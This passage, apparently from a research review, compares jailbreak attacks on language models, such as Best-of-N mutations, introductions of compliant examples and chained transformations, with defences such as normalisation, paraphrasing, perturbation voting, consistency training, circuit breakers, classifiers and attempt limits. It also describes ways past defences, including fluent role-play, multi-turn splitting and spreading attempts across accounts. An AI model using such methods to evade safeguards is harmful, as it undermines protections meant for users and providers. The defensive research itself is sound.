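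But trying each of the 20 changes once, without chaining them, worked about as well, and a single random chain had a low success rate. Huang concludes that a random chain is about as effective on average as a single change. If every request were equally difficult, a 7% chance of success per attempt would produce an 84% success rate after 25 independent attempts. The main benefit of chaining here is that it provides thousands of variants to try instead of only 20.

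#### Best-of-N with an added introduction

The strongest evidence that mutations reinforce each other comes from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, which also tested placing an introduction before each request and applying random changes to both. For most target models, an attacker model wrote the introduction, but for Claude 3.5 Sonnet it consisted of 100 examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The table shows the results for text.

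| Model | Best-of-N alone, 6,000 attempts | With introduction, 6,000 attempts | Attempts needed to match Best-of-N alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.2% | 89.2% | 218 |
| GPT-4o | 86.2% | 96.9% | 149 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44.7% | 56.6% | 353 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 57.9% | 93.7% | 71 |

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the combined attack needed 274 attempts to reach 74% according to the paper's introduction, but 218 according to its detailed results. The lower figure fits the paper's claim of a 28-fold saving, though the saving is large with either figure.

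The examples alone succeeded on only 6.3% of requests to Claude, and the random changes alone on 74.2%. If the two had worked independently, the expected combined rate would have been 1 − (1 − 0.742)(1 − 0.063), or 75.8%. The actual rate was 89.2%. But the 6.3% appears to come from one attempt per request, while the other rates come from 6,000. Sending the examples with the unmutated request 6,000 times might succeed much more often, which would raise the expected rate and narrow the gap.

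In speech tests on Gemini 1.5 Flash, the best spoken introduction succeeded on 76.7% of requests without any random changes, while Best-of-N alone succeeded on 70.4% in 6,000 attempts. Combining an introduction with Best-of-N raised the success rate to 94.3%. If the researchers used the same introduction in both tests, we would expect 93.1% from two methods that worked independently, so the methods would have barely reinforced each other.

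### Longer chains

Among the h4rm3l programs, success generally rose with the number of transformations. The search kept learning from successful examples and may have produced longer programs as it improved, so this trend doesn't show that adding a transformation makes a program better. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, adding more elements to the three-part combination raised success on GPT-4 from 56% to 69% and then 94%. On Claude v1.3, success rose from 66% to 84% and then fell to 81%.

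Each addition can also make the original request harder for the model to follow. In a related test on Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* (2026) bundled a harmful request with harmless tasks. Adding even a few of these tasks often got the model to answer a request it had refused when asked alone. As the number of tasks grew, several models' replies became less faithful to the harmful request. Testing every long chain is also impractical, since *DARWIN*'s 200 strategies alone allow about 8 million sequences of three.

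## Which defences reduce success?

The strongest evidence is for classifiers that check both the request and the reply, and Anthropic's latest version flags only about 1 in 2,000 ordinary exchanges. Cleaning up altered characters takes little compute but does little against rewording. Most defences make each attempt less likely to succeed, which delays an attacker who can keep trying but doesn't stop them.

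| Defence | Where it acts | Channels it can cover | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalising text | Before the model reads the prompt | Characters | Almost none |
| Paraphrasing | Before the model reads the prompt | Characters, some wording | One extra model call |
| Voting over perturbed copies | Across several replies to one prompt | Mainly characters | Several replies, possibly in parallel |
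| Training on mutated prompts | In the model's weights | Those in the training data and similar ones | None |
| Changing internal representations | In the model's weights | Potentially any | None |
| Classifiers | On the prompt, the reply or both | Any that the classifier can read | From almost none to several model calls |
| Limits on attempts | Across one account's prompts | All | None until the limit |

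### Normalising the text

Normalising turns unusual characters back into ordinary ones. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a typical sequence, used in its detector of AI-written text. A program replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets, straightens curly quotation marks, strips accents, deletes invisible characters and collapses extra spaces. This takes almost no time, but stripping accents can change meaning in some languages. In French, "où" (where) becomes "ou" (or).

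A defence against look-alike letters needs its own list of them, because NFKC, a standard Unicode normalisation method, doesn't convert a Cyrillic letter into the Latin letter it resembles. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), look-alike letters fooled a detector of AI-written text 41% of the time, with or without NFKC.

In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) tested a fuller program with a small Polish safety classifier and 520 prompts. The table shows how often each kind of change altered one of the classifier's predictions.

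| Change | Without normalising | With normalising |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Digits for letters | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Inserted spaces | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated characters | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Missing accents | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several changes at once | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Average | 8.7% | 3.0% |

These figures are close to a best case, since the researchers were reversing changes they had made themselves. Ordinary typos are harder to undo. A spelling corrector can fix many of them but can also damage a correct request. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives the example of a robot told to "put the pan on the tray". If the corrector's vocabulary includes "pen" but not "pan", it may change the instruction so that the robot moves a pen.

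Normalising a mutated request can at best make the model treat it like the plain one, which helps only if the model refuses the plain one. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, sent 300 harmful requests to five small models. The models gave harmful answers to 22.9% of the plain requests but only 2.4% of the same requests with digits in place of letters and emoji added. Of the 343 cases in which a plain request got a harmful answer, the models misunderstood the altered version in 242 and replied safely in 67. Normalising these prompts would probably have increased the number of harmful answers, mostly from Mistral 7B, which answered 91% of the plain requests.

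A program that removes suspicious sentences can also reduce the success of attacks, but it works best on the kinds of sentences it was designed to catch. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) tested prompt injection on Laya, a small model that chooses between listed options instead of writing replies. They wrote a cleaning program using some of their attacks and tested it on others. It cut the success rate of the injected sentences it was designed for from 22.9% to 6.5%, but the rate for newly worded ones fell only from 36.8% to 27.0%. Accuracy on unaltered text did not change.

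### Paraphrasing the prompt

In a paraphrasing defence, one model rewrites the user's prompt and the target model answers the rewritten version. Rewriting can remove strange characters and some misleading framing, but a faithful paraphrase of a harmful request is still harmful.

Niloy and Rahaman tested paraphrasing on two of their seven models, using ten disguised requests and ten role-play requests. Attack success fell from 45% to 5% on Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral 7B. The rise is only two prompts out of 20, so it could easily be chance. Paraphrasing also increased Mistral's average response time from 4.2 to 7.0 seconds. The defence blocked none of ten harmless prompts, but counting blocked prompts would miss any paraphrase that changed the user's question.

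The system-prompt reminder described earlier did better overall. It cut attack success by 40 percentage points on both models and caused no consistent delay, but the researchers did not measure how often it led to wrongful refusals. A keyword filter cut success by 15 and 20 points on the two models, and a filter for odd-looking text made no difference. All these results come from the same 20 prompts and a flawed judge.

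### Voting over perturbed copies

Random mutations can also serve as a defence. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each and gets a reply to every copy. A judge then decides which replies are jailbreaks. The defence returns a reply that agrees with the majority verdict (*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, 2025).

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse questions about library hours, but an attacker finds that the model answers one written with random capitals. The defence makes five copies of the attacker's prompt and changes two characters in each.

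| Copy | Reply | Jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|
| whAt tImE dOes The liBRarq clOse oN S7nDay? | Refusal | No |
| whAt tI#E dOes The liBRary cl0se oN SunDay? | "At five" | Yes |
| whAt tImE dPes The liBRary clOse vN SunDay? | Refusal | No |
| wkAt tImE dOes The liBRary clOse oN SunDiy? | Refusal | No |
| whAt tImE dOes Thw liBRary clOse oN Su9Day? | Refusal | No |

Only one of the five replies is a jailbreak, so the user gets a refusal. If each copy independently has a chance *r* of getting an answer, the attack succeeds with probability

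P(at least 3 of 5) = 10*r*³(1 − *r*)² + 5*r*⁴(1 − *r*) + *r*⁵

| Chance for each copy (*r*) | Chance after voting |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001% |
| 20% | 5.8% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 90% | 99.1% |

Voting across altered copies of a prompt helps when small changes usually make the attack fail, and it backfires when the model would answer most of the copies. It should therefore work well against most successful Best-of-N variants, which usually failed when resent. But an attacker could keep searching for one of the rarer variants that work nearly every time. SmoothLLM's mathematical guarantee also depends on attacks being fragile. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), it assumes that the string added by the attacker always stops working once a given number of its characters have changed.

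Fluent jailbreaks, such as role-play, don't meet this condition, because changing a few letters leaves their meaning intact. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested 100 of them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The average success rate was 13.3% without a defence, 15.2% with voting over ten perturbed copies of the prompt and 16.0% with voting over seven rewrites. These increases could be due to chance, but they give no sign that voting helped. On Phi-4, voting over perturbed copies raised the rate from 24% to 38%. A perplexity filter, which looks for improbable text, flagged none of the fluent prompts at any threshold.

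Voting over ten copies means generating ten replies. A service could generate them in parallel to limit the delay, but it would still pay for the computation. According to *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025), most related defences also need a second model to judge or paraphrase, and developers must protect that model too. Pratap and colleagues did not measure wrongful refusals, but they note that SmoothLLM lost some usefulness on harmless requests in its original tests.

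### Training on mutated prompts

A developer can also train the model to respond to a mutated request as it would to the plain one. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) collected a model's refusals of plain requests, then trained it to give the same replies to disguised versions. On one set of harmful requests, the training cut the attack success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%.

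The trained model also refused more harmless requests, answering only 75.5% of those that resembled harmful ones. The researchers chose difficult cases, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. They expect that adding harmless examples to the training would reduce these refusals, but did not test this.

The choice of training examples affects which channels the defence covers. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) pairs 100 direct requests with jailbreak versions from PAIR, so the training concentrates on wording and framing. In Khan and P's tests, training on four kinds of attack cut the success of newly worded injections from 33.4% to 3.4%, but success with new character tricks and irrelevant filler text fell only from 25.4% to 20.2%. Character changes may be harder to train against. Training Laya only on character noise cut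 the share of correct answers lost to that noise by 5.8 percentage points, while training it only on injected commands cut the success of such commands by 22.1 points.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports better results on altered text. Its training method cut the average success rate of attacks using Base64, a simple cipher and vowel removal from 1.3% to 0.1% on five open models. The starting rate was so low that the test is weak evidence of how the method would handle stronger attacks. Developers may also have to keep retraining, since Howe and colleagues found that attackers could offset extra adversarial training with a smaller increase in computation.

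Another defence against prompt injection is to train a model for one task and never teach it to follow general instructions. In *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, Suri and McCrae (2025) trained three small models to summarise product reviews. Evolved injections succeeded 10% to 25% of the time on these models and every time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had the same training data but already followed instructions. The small models' summaries overlapped less with the reference summaries, scoring 0.29 to 0.43 compared with 0.88 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, partly because GPT-3.5 had written the references.

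### Changing internal representations

Some training methods act on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The best known, circuit breakers, trains the model so that starting to produce harmful content disrupts its activations. This could in principle work for any channel, since the defence responds to the activations rather than the form of the prompt.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reported that its attack still succeeded on 52% of requests to a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, using up to 10,000 text variants per request. The attack succeeded on 94% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B without circuit breakers, but the defence may not explain the entire difference because the underlying models also differed.

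Irpan and colleagues also trained the model to make its activations on a disguised prompt match those on the plain one. On average across two tests, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash still succeeded 38.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% after training on replies, but the model answered 88.3% of the harmless look-alike requests instead of 75.5%.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) found activation consistency training competitive with other training-based defences on five reasoning models. The trained models still refused after the researchers replaced their reasoning with compliant reasoning from the original model.

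### Classifiers on requests and replies

A separate model can check a prompt before the main model sees it. In *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025) asked a checking model several times whether a prompt was dangerous or looked like a jailbreak. Each "yes" added 2 to the prompt's score and each "no" subtracted 1. They blocked the prompt if the total was positive, so with five checks, two "yes" answers were enough to block it.

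The checker blocked 99.5% to 100% of the prompts in each set of Best-of-N variants, whether it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five checks or Llama 3 8B with 25. Llama blocked 99.8% of the variants that had jailbroken it. A model can apparently classify a request as harmful when asked to assess it, yet still answer it when asked directly.

Claude wrongly blocked none of the 250 normal prompts and Llama blocked one, but these prompts had no random character changes. Those changes may themselves have made the harmful prompts look suspicious, so a harmless user who types badly could be blocked more often.

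Anthropic's classifiers also check the reply, which may be in plain text even when the request is disguised. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a final system that monitors every exchange with a *probe*, a simple formula applied to the main model's activations. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which reads the request and reply together. The table compares this system with earlier versions. A jailbreak is high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in substantial detail.

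| System | Computing cost relative to the first row | High-risk jailbreaks found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

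The savings in computation are clearer than the improvement in security. If the final system had been only as robust as the first, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one high-risk jailbreak. Even so, one success in roughly 198,000 attempts by human testers is strong evidence that the final system is hard to defeat.

The refusal rate has fallen from 0.38% of traffic in Anthropic's original 2025 system, which also added 23% to computing costs, to 0.05% in the new one. The new figure comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, during which the classifiers flagged exchanges but did not block them. Some flagged exchanges may have been harmful, so the wrongful refusal rate could be lower. It could also be much higher for some scientists, because the classifiers target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the probe flagged more harmless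 scientific requests than the other classifiers did. The tests provide little evidence about requests in other areas.

Attackers who adapt to a particular defence have typically found ways past defences that once worked well.

### Limiting repeated attempts

Lowering the chance of success per attempt helps less than it seems to when the attacker can keep trying. The table applies the ASR@N formula to a goal with a 1% chance of success per attempt, then to the same goal with defences that cut this chance to a half or one five-hundredth of its original value. The last column is roughly what Armstrong and colleagues expect from their checker, assuming it is equally likely to miss any variant.

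| Attempts | 1% per attempt | 0.5% per attempt | 0.002% per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 5% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 99.3% | 2% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 18% |

Halving each attempt's chance of success means the attacker needs about twice as many attempts, even when goals vary in difficulty. The attack success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 78% after 10,000 attempts. Halving the chance would have lowered it to the rate after 5,000 attempts, which is about 74% under the power law fitted earlier.

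Khan and P found a similar pattern with prompt injection. Their cleaning program lowered the average success of a single attack string from 23% to 18%. When they counted an attack as successful if any of 34 strings worked, the rate was 87% without the program and 84% with it. Training reduced success more, but the rate still rose from 5% for the average string to 58% for the best of 34.

A cap on attempts limits this growth. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a cap of 100 attempts per request would have held success to 41% instead of 78%. A provider could do much better by suspending accounts that send too many flagged prompts. If a checker flags 99.8% of mutated prompts, an account suspended after ten flags would usually be stopped at its tenth attempt. Under the assumptions in the last column, its chance of success by then would be about 0.02%. Anthropic did something similar when it noticed the h4rm3l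 experiments and added filters to the researchers' account.

Such a limit adds no delay for most users, but it can turn occasional false alarms into a suspension. With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a harmless user would reach ten flags after about 2,500 prompts on average. The provider would therefore need to count flags over a short period or have a person review the account.

Detection is harder when each message looks harmless. Pratap and colleagues tested a monitor on conversations that spread a harmful request over four turns, and it flagged only 12% of the successful jailbreaks. Repeated variants of one request should be easier to spot, but an attacker can divide them among several accounts. Account limits do not protect a model that attackers run on their own computers, and they do little against prompt injection, where the malicious text arrives through an innocent user's account.
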